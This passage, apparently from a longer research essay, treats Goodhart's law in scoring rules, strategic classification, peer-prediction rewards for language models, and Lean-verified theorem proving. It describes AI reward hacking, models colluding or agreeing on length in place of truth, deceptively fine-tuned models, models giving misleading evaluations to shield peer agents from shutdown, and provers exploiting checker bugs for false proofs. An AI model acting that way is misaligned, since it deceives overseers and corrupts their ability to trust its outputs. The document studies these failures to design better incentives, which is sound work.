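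Proper scoring rules can fail with conditional forecasts because the forecaster can influence which forecast gets tested. Suppose a company will choose whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% for plan A and 25% for plan B. If the forecasts are honest, the company chooses A and the expected reward is −0.25. A forecaster who says 20% for A and 25% for B steers the company to B, whose outcome is easier to predict, raising the expected reward to about −0.19. The false forecast for A is never tested because the company doesn't try A. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule avoids this kind of problem.

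They offer two remedies. The first bases the forecaster's pay mainly on the company's result. Suppose the forecaster receives 1 if the chosen plan succeeds, plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). Honest forecasts then earn 0.65 on average and the false ones 0.41. The weight on the Brier score must be smaller than the difference between the plans' chances of success, or the forecaster might again prefer the more predictable plan. The company therefore needs to know roughly how large that difference is.

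The second remedy removes the reward for predictability by subtracting an estimate of the event's uncertainty from the Brier score. If the event happens in a fraction m of n independent trials under the same forecast p, the penalty is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The average penalty is exactly the squared error of the forecast, even with only two trials. In the earlier example, only a forecast of 30% has an average penalty of zero. The forecaster no longer gains by steering the company to plan B, but it doesn't lose by doing so either, because its forecast for B is accurate. The method also needs repeated outcomes under the same forecast, which a single bank run can't provide.

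### A test that rewards copying

People can also raise a score without making any forecast. Suppose a teacher wants students to learn and rewards them for their score on a test. An hour of study adds 2 points to the score and 2 units of knowledge, while an hour of copying adds 3 points and no knowledge. A student with ten hours can earn 20 points by studying or 30 by copying, so the student copies. This is causal Goodhart. It is also adversarial, because the student wants a high score.

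Research on strategic classification studies people who change their measured features in response to a scoring rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that the field's standard models assume these changes leave the true outcome unchanged. Under that assumption, every response is gaming, and the designer tries to prevent it. The assumption fits a student who copies, but studying changes what the student knows, and the teacher wants to encourage it.

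Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a designer can do that. They prove that no grade based only on the test score will work if a higher score always earns a better grade. A student can replace an hour of study with 40 minutes of copying, get the same score and use the remaining 20 minutes to raise it further. Raising the stakes or changing the curve cannot fix this. Capping the score at 20 points would not make studying the better choice either, because copying still reaches 20 points faster, in 6 hours and 40 minutes.

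Making copying less productive does help. If supervision and penalties reduce what a student gains from copying by more than one point an hour on average, study raises the score faster. The teacher could also add an oral exam where study earns 2 points an hour and copying earns nothing. Study would then be the better choice as long as the written test counted for less than two thirds of the grade.

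### Two measures that are both easy to cheat

More surprisingly, the second measure can be just as easy to cheat as the first. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example the teacher also grades homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, an hour of copying on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework alone. The grade is a weighted average of the two scores, so each hour adds the following:

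| Weight on the test | Study | Copying on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Study is the best use of time if the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. Copying is better at raising either score by itself, but only study raises both. To match an hour of study, a student would have to spend 40 minutes copying on the test and another 40 copying homework. The general condition for this classroom is that the two replacement times add up to at least an hour, or

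2/3 + 2/3 ≥ 1.

If copying added 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 24 + 24 = 48 minutes, and no weights would work.

Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this to any number of activities and measures. A designer can induce a given mix of activities unless some other mix produces at least the same scores with less effort. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can induce the mix, a weighted sum of the scores can too. Diminishing returns may change which weights are needed, but they don't affect whether suitable weights exist.

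The guarantee covers only the activities in the model. If students could buy a set of answers that added 2.5 points an hour to both scores, buying answers would beat study under every weighting. The guarantee also assumes students respond optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who may not fully know the scoring rule or how their actions affect their features. A student who wrongly thinks only the test counts will still copy.

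### Effort that moves to the measured task

A test can distort effort even when nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. The lessons in basic skills would be real teaching, but they would take time from work that no test measured.

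In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, how burdensome a worker finds the job depends on the total attention given to all tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. A fixed wage can be best even when a good measure of one task is available and workers respond strongly to incentives, but only if they do a reasonable amount of each task without a bonus.

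An employer can also reduce the rewards for competing activities, for example by limiting private business during working hours. Or it can divide the job. If one teacher handles basic skills and another handles higher-level thinking, the school can reward the first for test results without drawing the second away from unmeasured work.

A programme in Kenya shows how such pay can fail. According to a study quoted in the blog post *Teaching to the Test*, teachers with exam-based incentives did not attend more often but held more exam preparation sessions. Their pupils' scores rose at first, then fell back to about the comparison group's level by the end of the programme. This suggests the teachers raised the scores without much lasting learning.

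*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* uses the same model to predict that AI systems will neglect unmeasured qualities, but it assumes that each kind of effort improves only one quality. In the classroom, studying raises both the measured scores and the unmeasured knowledge, so the teacher can get students to spend all their time acquiring knowledge without measuring it directly. If an AI developer can find measures with this property, the neglect of unmeasured qualities is not inevitable.

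### Telling gaming from improvement

The teacher in these examples already knows that study produces knowledge and copying does not, but in other cases it is harder to tell whether an action improves the outcome or only raises the score. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) consider a company that prefers job applicants with many open-source software contributions. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may contribute more. Past data could show the same correlation in both cases, but rewarding contributions improves applicants' skills only in the first.

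Miller and colleagues define improvement as the average change in the true outcome when people respond to a rule. If that change is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, it encourages gaming. By this definition, ten hours of study count as an improvement of 20 units of knowledge, and ten hours of copying count as no improvement.

Whether a rule leads to improvement depends on how much effort each action takes as well as on what the action causes. Rewarding only features that cause the desired outcome is therefore neither necessary nor enough to ensure improvement. For example, a test score is an effect of knowledge, not a cause of it, but rewarding the score alone would still make students study if copying added only 1 point an hour and studying added more.

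Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing good incentives would also be a method for discovering causes. Suppose a researcher knows that two quantities are directly linked but not which one affects the other. The researcher can use the method to look for a rule that would improve the second quantity when people can change only the first. If the method finds one, the first quantity affects the second, and if none exists, the second affects the first. Repeating this for every link shows the direction of each. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average.

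Good incentives are still possible, and Miller and colleagues say that their results are "not hardness results per se". A company could run an experiment in which it encourages some programmers to contribute and later tests everyone's skills. But it generally cannot work out the right incentive from past correlations alone.

### Learning from the way people respond

People's responses to a scoring rule can serve as an experiment that shows which features cause an outcome and which only correlate with it. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) describes a university whose records show that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. Only the grades affect success, but the data might suggest that wealthy families with good cars also tend to have children with good grades. If admissions officers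 give weight to cars, families will rent better ones. The new students will do no better at university, the correlation will weaken, and the next version of the formula will give cars less weight.

In an extreme version, an applicant's grade and car value have always been equal, and success equals the grade. A formula that gives each a weight of one half fits the old data perfectly. If applicants then raise their car value by 2, the formula predicts that success will rise by 1, but it doesn't change. Refitting the formula to the new data gives grades a weight of 1 and cars a weight of 0, which no amount of data could have shown without the gaming.

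Bechavod and colleagues prove that periodic refitting recovers the true weights of the features that enough people change. It can fail for features that nobody changes. Suppose one feature has a true weight of 1 and another has a true weight of 2, but the initial formula gives more weight to the first. Everyone works on that one, so the data contains no information about the other, and a standard fitting method gives the other a weight of zero. People then have no reason to change it, and the formula never improves. The proposed solution is to put a large weight on untested features so that people will try them. A university that did this would spend some years rewarding applicants for things that might be useless.

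The method also requires people to actually change the features being measured. Renting a car changes which car arrives on the visit day. A student who copies on an exam raises the score without changing the mastery it is meant to measure, so the university would see that higher scores did not lead to better results. It might then reduce the weight on exams even though mastery matters. Bechavod and colleagues therefore exclude such deceit from their model.

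### Which proofs include causal effects

The usual proof for a scoring rule compares the expected rewards of different reports using the same probability of the event for each. Boeken and colleagues note that a 1956 paper by McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither party can influence the event. A proof that relies on this assumption doesn't protect against such influence. A proof can cover it by letting the outcome vary with the agent's action before comparing rewards. The proof for the exponential scoring rule does this for any influence up to a known limit, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof does it for a known list of activities.

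In the classroom, the teacher can check how much error the proof allows. If the test and homework count equally, study is the best choice unless copying adds more than 4 points an hour. If the test counts for 60%, the limit for copying on the test falls to about 3.3 points an hour. A teacher who is unsure how productive copying is should therefore choose equal weights.

No choice of weights protects against a mistake about the value of the intended activity. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem guarantees that students will study, but the teacher has to know that study produces knowledge. Miller and colleagues mention employers who reward punctuality to increase productivity, and they cite evidence suggesting that this does not work. An incentive-compatible reward could make every employee punctual without raising productivity.

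## Language models scored against one another's answers

Developers often have no answer key for the hardest questions they ask a language model, and a judge weaker than the model may miss a convincing falsehood. Peer prediction is a way to reward honest answers in this situation. It scores each participant by how well their answer helps to predict another participant's.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced peer prediction for product reviews. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good, in which case it satisfies 85% of buyers, or bad, in which case it satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied buyer thinks the next buyer is 54% likely to be satisfied, so a buyer paid for agreement would falsely report satisfaction. Peer prediction turns each report into a forecast of the next one and pays the reviewer by a proper scoring rule. A report of dissatisfaction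 becomes a 54% forecast that the next buyer will report satisfaction. This matches what the dissatisfied buyer believes, so honesty has the highest expected score.

### Two models and one claim

Suppose two language models judge whether a claim is true. True and false claims are equally common, each model's judgement is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both models and whoever calculates the reward use these numbers as their shared prior. Under this prior, if one model judges the claim true, the other agrees with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

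The reward depends on how this probability compares with 50%, the probability without the first model's answer. It is log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 if the answers agree and log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.64 if they disagree. If the other model is honest, an honest answer earns 0.10 on average and a false one earns −0.30, so honesty is an equilibrium.

There are other equilibria. If one model always answers "true", the other does best by doing the same, and each gets a reward of 0.44 per claim, more than four times the reward for honesty. If one model swaps the labels, saying "true" when it judges a claim false, the other does best by swapping too, and each gets 0.10, the same as for honesty.

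Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give an example with a plumber who is 80% likely to be good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of clients and bad ones 15%. A client's report earns money only if it matches another client's, with payments of $2.62 for matching complaints and $1.54 for matching praise. Honest clients earn about $1.41 on average, but if all clients always complain, each earns $2.62. To prevent this, Jurca and Faltings compare each report with at least four others and pay more when all but one of them match it than when all do. Even a good plumber sometimes disappoints a client, so perfect agreement is slight evidence that the reports are not honest.

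### A weak model as the predictor

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. A third model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer (the target) with the help of another's (the source). The expert reads a few past questions with both participants' answers. It then gives the probability of the target's full written answer to a new question, once with the source's answer in view and once without it. The source's score is

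log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

added up over all targets and experts.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Honest answers and honest probabilities then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. At equilibrium, a source's expected score is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Altering an answer cannot increase this information. In the two-model example, if both models always answer "true" and the expert knows it, the expert can predict the answer without the source's help, so the source scores 0 instead of 0.44. Swapping the labels still gives the same expected score as answering honestly.

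Models trained on different data will not share a prior. The second theorem treats the priors of participants and experts as independent draws from one population, with limits on how much they vary. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by lying, except with some small probability δ. The theorem requires at least

(16K/ε) × ln(K/ε + a/δ)

participants and as many experts. Here a is the number of possible answers. K is the sum of two bounds, one on how strongly two participants' answers can be associated and one on how much priors can disagree about an answer. With a = 4, K = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 of each. Even that tolerance is loose, since an honest answer in the two-model example earns only 0.07 when measured in the same units (natural logarithms). Qiu and colleagues' experiments used a handful of participants and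 experts, so the theorem cannot explain their results.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score, using a 135-million-parameter model as the only expert. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge. But the researchers fixed the pairs beforehand, so the model could not search for answers that the expert would overrate.

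Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive versions of the same model. Direct ratings by a judge were worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers suggest that a misleading source harms a weak expert more because it depends on the source, while a strong expert can work out the answer without it. They found a similar trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

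The method was less reliable at identifying correct answers. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Even good scores tend to correlate weakly with a yes-or-no outcome, but with the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing possible experts on questions with known answers, so the method still needs a small answer key.

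### A score that needs no prior

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which one model writes answers and several others label each answer "correct" or "incorrect". The labellers' reward uses a formula from *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019). For each pair of labellers, the formula splits a batch of answers into two halves, counts how often each combination of their labels occurs in each half, and multiplies the determinants of the two resulting tables.

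Suppose that in each half, both models answer "correct" on four items, both answer "incorrect" on four others, and they disagree once in each direction. Each half's determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, so the reward, which is the product of the two determinants, is 225. If one model always answers "correct", half the entries in each table are zero, so both determinants and the reward are zero. If one model swaps its labels throughout, both determinants become −15 and the reward is still 225.

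Suppose a model says "correct" with probability a when it judges an answer correct and with probability b when it judges it incorrect. Its expected payment is the honest payment multiplied by (a − b)². This factor is 1 for honesty and for swapped labels, and lower for any other strategy. For example, a model that misreports a tenth of its judgements of each kind has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so it expects 64% of the honest payment. The other model's behaviour contributes a similar factor, which can reduce the payment but cannot make lying better than honesty. Chen and colleagues therefore claim that honesty is a dominant strategy.

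The claim requires the questions in a batch to be alike and each model to use the same strategy on all of them. The models' judgements must be independent given the true answer, and Kong's version also rules out communication. Even then, swapping the labels always ties with honesty, and honesty is certain to beat the other strategies only if at least one informative peer is honest. Chen and colleagues also prove that repeated updates lead the models to an honest equilibrium, but they restrict the models to policies close to a truthful one, which excludes the other equilibria from the start.

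The majority vote of three labellers, each with about 7 billion parameters, scored 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many subjects, it scored 70.7% compared with 60.0%. The weakest labeller's accuracy on MMLU rose from 42% to 69%, about level with the other two. The models probably moved towards a common answer, and on these questions the common answer was usually right.

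### Agreeing on something other than the truth

Models can also learn to agree on something useless. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained with a majority-vote reward, which gives credit to each sampled answer that matches the most common one. The model learned to answer 0 to unrelated science questions and received full reward, even though its written reasoning reached the right answers.

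*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, cites a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Agreement can still be a good signal early in training. In one case, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority.

Multi-task scoring takes the agreement between models' answers to the same question and subtracts the agreement expected between their answers to unrelated questions, so models that give every question the same answer score zero. But Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that participants can coordinate on a feature that is easy to see. For example, students grading each other's essays could base the grades on length without reading anything.

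In the two-model example, suppose half of the claims are long and length is unrelated to truth. The expected payments per claim are as follows, with the determinant score in Kong's normalized form:

| What both models do | Fixed payments | Expert that learns their habits | Agreement minus chance | Determinant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.0081 |
| Always answer "true" | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
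| Swap the labels | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.0081 |
| Answer "true" to long claims only | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |

Every score in the table rewards answering by length more than answering honestly. An expert that saw the claims and recognized the length rule could predict both answers unaided and would give no reward, but a weak expert might not recognize the rule. Gao and colleagues prove that a scoring method that uses only the participants' reports, with no prior knowledge of how their judgements are distributed, cannot guarantee that honesty is the most rewarding equilibrium.

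This also limits Chen and colleagues' claim that honesty is a dominant strategy. The proof compares honesty only with strategies that distort a model's own judgement, much as the auction proof compares only bids. If a peer bases its answers on length, an honest model scores zero on average, while a model that also bases its answers on length scores 0.0625.

Qiu and colleagues' theorems do not cover collusion, but the researchers ran tests with one, two or three deceptive models among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when two or three participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers outscored deceptive ones when one or two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed with three. Even then, a participant that switched from honesty to deception generally lowered its own score.

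Models can also reach a collusive outcome without planning to. In *PROVE* (2026), an agent decides whether to accept a peer's work without evidence. If the peer is usually right, accepting earns the most reward, and agents that learn from feedback drift towards accepting. A penalty for harmful results had to exceed about 11 to reverse this incentive, and the required penalty grows without limit as the peer's accuracy approaches 100%.

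### Errors that models share

Models that answer honestly can still make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agree more on wrong answers.

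The theorems on honesty guarantee only that a model reports its own answer, so they still hold when models share a misconception. But peer scores then become less reliable for finding the best model, because the models' errors are not independent. Kong's proof that the determinant score ranks participants by quality, on average, assumes independent errors and at least three informative participants.

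Suppose instead that two models with the same training always give the same label and are right 70% of the time, while a third model is right 90% of the time and errs independently. Each of the first two models scores 0.0625 against the other and 0.0064 against the third, for a total of 0.0689. The third model's total is 0.0128. If the first two models' errors were independent, each would total 0.0080, and the third model, which is the most accurate, would rank first.

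### Changed beliefs and outside stakes

Payments based on a prior can also make lying more profitable than honesty when the prior changes. Suppose the plumber's reputation improves and clients now think the plumber is 95% likely to be good, but the payments stay the same. A dissatisfied client then expects $0.87 for an honest complaint and $1.03 for false praise. Jurca and Faltings avoid this by recalculating the payments for each new batch of reports. Language models' answers change during training, so an expert's information about them also needs regular updates. The determinant score needs no prior, but it still assumes that all questions in a batch come from the same distribution.

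A participant may also care about something other than the payment. With the original payments, an honest client expects to earn about $1 more than a dishonest one, so a rival plumber who would gain $20 from a bad review will lie. Miller and colleagues' payments can be scaled up, and multiplying them by more than 20 would make honesty the better choice again, but the designer has to know roughly how much a participant could gain elsewhere by lying.

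This is hard to know for language models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that models sometimes gave misleading evaluations, without being asked, to protect another AI agent from shutdown. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but found that models protected human employees to a similar extent.

### Why honesty in equilibrium protects less

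If honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, the designer needs to know how a model expects the others to answer, as well as that it pursues the reward. In the two-model example with fixed payments, suppose dishonest peers always answer "true". A model that judges a claim false should then say so only if it assigns at least a 74% probability to its peer being honest. Under the determinant score, peers that always give the same answer no longer affect whether honesty earns the most reward, but peers that answer by length still do. If the dishonest peers answer by length, honesty earns the most reward only if at least 89% of peers are honest.

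Adversarial Goodhart is harder to contain here because honesty is not a dominant strategy. A few models with outside goals can make dishonesty earn more reward for models that care only about the reward, without any agreement or side payment. If honesty were dominant, those lies would not give other models a reason to lie, though models could still collude by sharing the gains, as bidders can in a second-price auction.

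Checking some answers against the truth can make honesty a model's best strategy again, whatever the other models do. Suppose judging a claim honestly takes effort equivalent to 0.03 of reward, and an evaluator who is always right checks some of the claims. On checked claims, the reward is agreement with the evaluator minus chance agreement, which averages 0.30 for honesty and zero for answering by length. If unchecked claims earn a fixed reward, honesty becomes the best strategy once the evaluator checks 10% of claims.

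If unchecked claims instead earn their agreement with peers minus the agreement expected by chance, the evaluator has to check about 56% of claims before honesty earns everyone more than answering by length. Answering by length remains an equilibrium until the evaluator checks about 66%. Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, adding any of the peer prediction methods they considered never reduces the number of checks needed. The flat payment still requires an evaluator who can find the right answer, and there may be none for the hardest questions.

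## Theorem provers rewarded by a proof checker

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, even if nobody knew the proof in advance. Developers can reward an AI prover whenever the proof assistant accepts its proof, without relying on anyone's opinion of the answer.

### How Lean checks a proof

Many recent AI provers use a proof assistant called Lean. In Lean, a statement describes a kind of object, and a proof is an object that fits the description. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Checking a proof is mechanical, even for proofs that took years to find.

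People rarely write these objects by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that build the object by breaking the current goal into simpler ones. Tactics can have bugs, but a much smaller program called the kernel checks the finished object. If the kernel is correct, a faulty tactic can waste time but can't get a false statement accepted.

This makes acceptance an unusually good reward. The kernel checks every step, whereas a learned judge may overrate unfamiliar answers and a test suite runs a program on only some inputs. If a prover could only write proof steps, and the developer wanted just a proof of the formal statement, a valid proof would be the only way to earn the reward.

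### How AlphaProof learned

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a prover that Google DeepMind trained in this way. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses these outputs to choose which partial proofs to extend, and Lean carries out each tactic.

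The prover loses one point for every tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. An attempt ends only when Lean verifies a result or the computing budget runs out, so the prover can't avoid the penalties by leaving early, as the agent in the room did. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest part counts. The prover loses 7 points for branches of seven tactics and one, but only 4 for two branches of four, so the reward favors even splits.

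The network first trained on code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. For the next stage, a language model translated about 1 million problems into Lean, usually in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements. A program called the matchmaker repeatedly picked a statement and randomly assigned the prover either to prove or to disprove it. Successful attempts became training examples for the network, and the improved network made the next attempts. The matchmaker favoured new statements and those the prover solved only some of the time. This stage used as much computing as one TPU, Google's AI chip, would provide in about 80,000 days.

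The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. For the last two rows, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem.

| Average computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
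| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

### Provers in late 2026

Two later systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). General language models can now settle open conjectures in Lean with simple tools. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave models 492 conjectures about integer sequences, with a budget of up to $50 for each. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100, with a budget of $200 for each. Most of these conjectures had probably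 received little attention from mathematicians.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 harder conjectures from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them within $300 each, and three more in further attempts with varying budgets, including a 1931 conjecture that it disproved. OpenAI has also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and it posted a Lean proof alongside the ordinary one (Cook, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*).

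### What failed attempts teach

In further testing, GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other Erdős conjectures without settling any. A pass-or-fail reward gives all of those attempts the same score, including any that came close. The Brier score is nearly flat around its maximum, but this reward is the same for every failed attempt. A prover can learn from it which attempts to repeat only if some of them succeed. AlphaProof's training discarded failed attempts.

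If a proof needs 20 tactics and the prover picks each one correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 80% per step, it succeeds about once in 87. Hubert and colleagues relied on this effect. They started the network on human proofs, trained it on 80 million statements that varied widely in difficulty, and gave it extra training for hard problems on hundreds of thousands of variants of each, many of them simpler. The method still depends on some successes. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

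A developer can also score partial proofs. In Google DeepMind's later system, AlphaProof Nexus, language models rank unfinished proofs by how promising they look, and the search builds on the highest-ranked ones. A wrong ranking only misdirects the search, because the finished proof still has to pass the checker. Adamczewski's simpler agents settled over three times as many of the same conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, though they used newer models.

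### From an accepted file to a theorem

An accepted file shows a mathematician that a conjecture is true only if two conditions hold. Acceptance must guarantee that the formal statement follows from the standard axioms, which depends on the software and its settings. The formal statement must also match what the mathematician meant, which the kernel can't check because it has access only to the formal version.

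The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. One correct translation is:

For every number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime.

A small slip gives:

For every number N, there is a number p such that **if** p is greater than N, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

The second version is trivially true because p can equal N. In that case p is not greater than N, so the condition requires nothing of p. Lean would rightly accept the one-line proof, and the prover would earn full reward without proving anything about primes.

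Other translation errors make a true statement false. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A translator who overlooks this may write that a − b + b always equals a, which is false when a is 3 and b is 5. The prover can then earn reward by disproving the statement.

### How often translations go wrong

Before the 2024 IMO, experts judged whether AlphaProof's translation system had correctly formalized 100 problems, checking one translation of each. It was correct for 60% of the 50 IMO problems (33% in combinatorics) and 64% of the 50 Putnam problems. Such errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement to prove or disprove. The reward was incentive compatible for proving formal statements, but it would not have been for solving the original problems. At the competition, experts translated the problems by hand.

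Expert review doesn't catch every mistranslation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 formal statements, mostly from research mathematics, in which reviewers with expertise in both Lean and the subject check every contribution. Contributors have still had to fix 291 mistranslations, about one for every 26 statements now in the collection, and others may have gone unnoticed. Almost half misrepresented the original problem. In other cases the original left a condition unstated or was itself wrong.

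### Scores that came through a gap

In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved the problem. The proof is correct, but it settles an easier question than the one Erdős probably had in mind.

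Defective statements also affected Adamczewski's results. A second checker, Comparator, confirmed all of Claude Opus 4.8's accepted results except those for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also passed two proofs that the first checker had run out of resources to check, so the total fell from 147 to 144.

Some gaps exist because a Lean file can run programs, add axioms and change what familiar symbols mean. A model of proving that lists only proof steps leaves these actions out, much as the auction proof left out bidding under two names. Rute (2025) showed in *A better Lean checker* that a file could redefine a basic operation and make a false-looking statement pass all the official checks of the time. Rute also mentions a subtler case in which a DeepSeek prover tricked Lean.

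The kernel itself has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel was missing a check on one class of definitions, which made it possible to prove any statement. The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in that checker. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of the report.

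More bugs emerged within weeks. According to the August release notes from Lean (2026), OpenAI's internal models found another kernel flaw, and an OpenAI agent used it to build two false proofs. Nanoda rejected both but accepted a false proof based on a separate flaw.

People reported these bugs, and the developers fixed them. In an automated training run, a false proof that exploited such a bug would be rewarded, and the prover would learn to produce more like it. This is adversarial Goodhart, and it can occur even if the prover has no aim beyond its reward.

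### Why hard problems favour flaws

Flawed statements matter more as the problems get harder. Suppose 4% of the statements in a collection have a flaw that makes them easy, and a prover settles 90% of those. The share of its successes that come from flawed statements then depends on how well it does on the sound ones:

| Sound statements it settles | Successes from flawed statements |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
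| 30% | 11% |
| 3% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

This is extremal Goodhart, because the checker's acceptance is a good sign of a real solution on ordinary exercises but can be a poor one on problems that are almost never solved. *Formal Conjectures* reports such a pattern. Its maintainers run automatic provers on the collection, and when they inspect the results, they mainly find mistranslations.

The effect depends on how many statements are flawed. Human reviewers checked all 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus settled from Adamczewski's 492 and found no mistranslations. If 4% of the 492 had been flawed as in the table, about 18 of the 44 would have been flawed. Conjectures about integer sequences use only simple definitions, so they are probably easier to translate than most research problems.

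Making more attempts to prove a single statement carries a similar risk. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a valid proof and a one-in-a-million chance of finding a bug in the checker. The first accepted file is then about 1,000 times as likely to exploit the bug as to contain a valid proof. If the statement is false, every accepted proof exploits a bug, and using more computing power only produces such a proof sooner.

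### Closing the gaps

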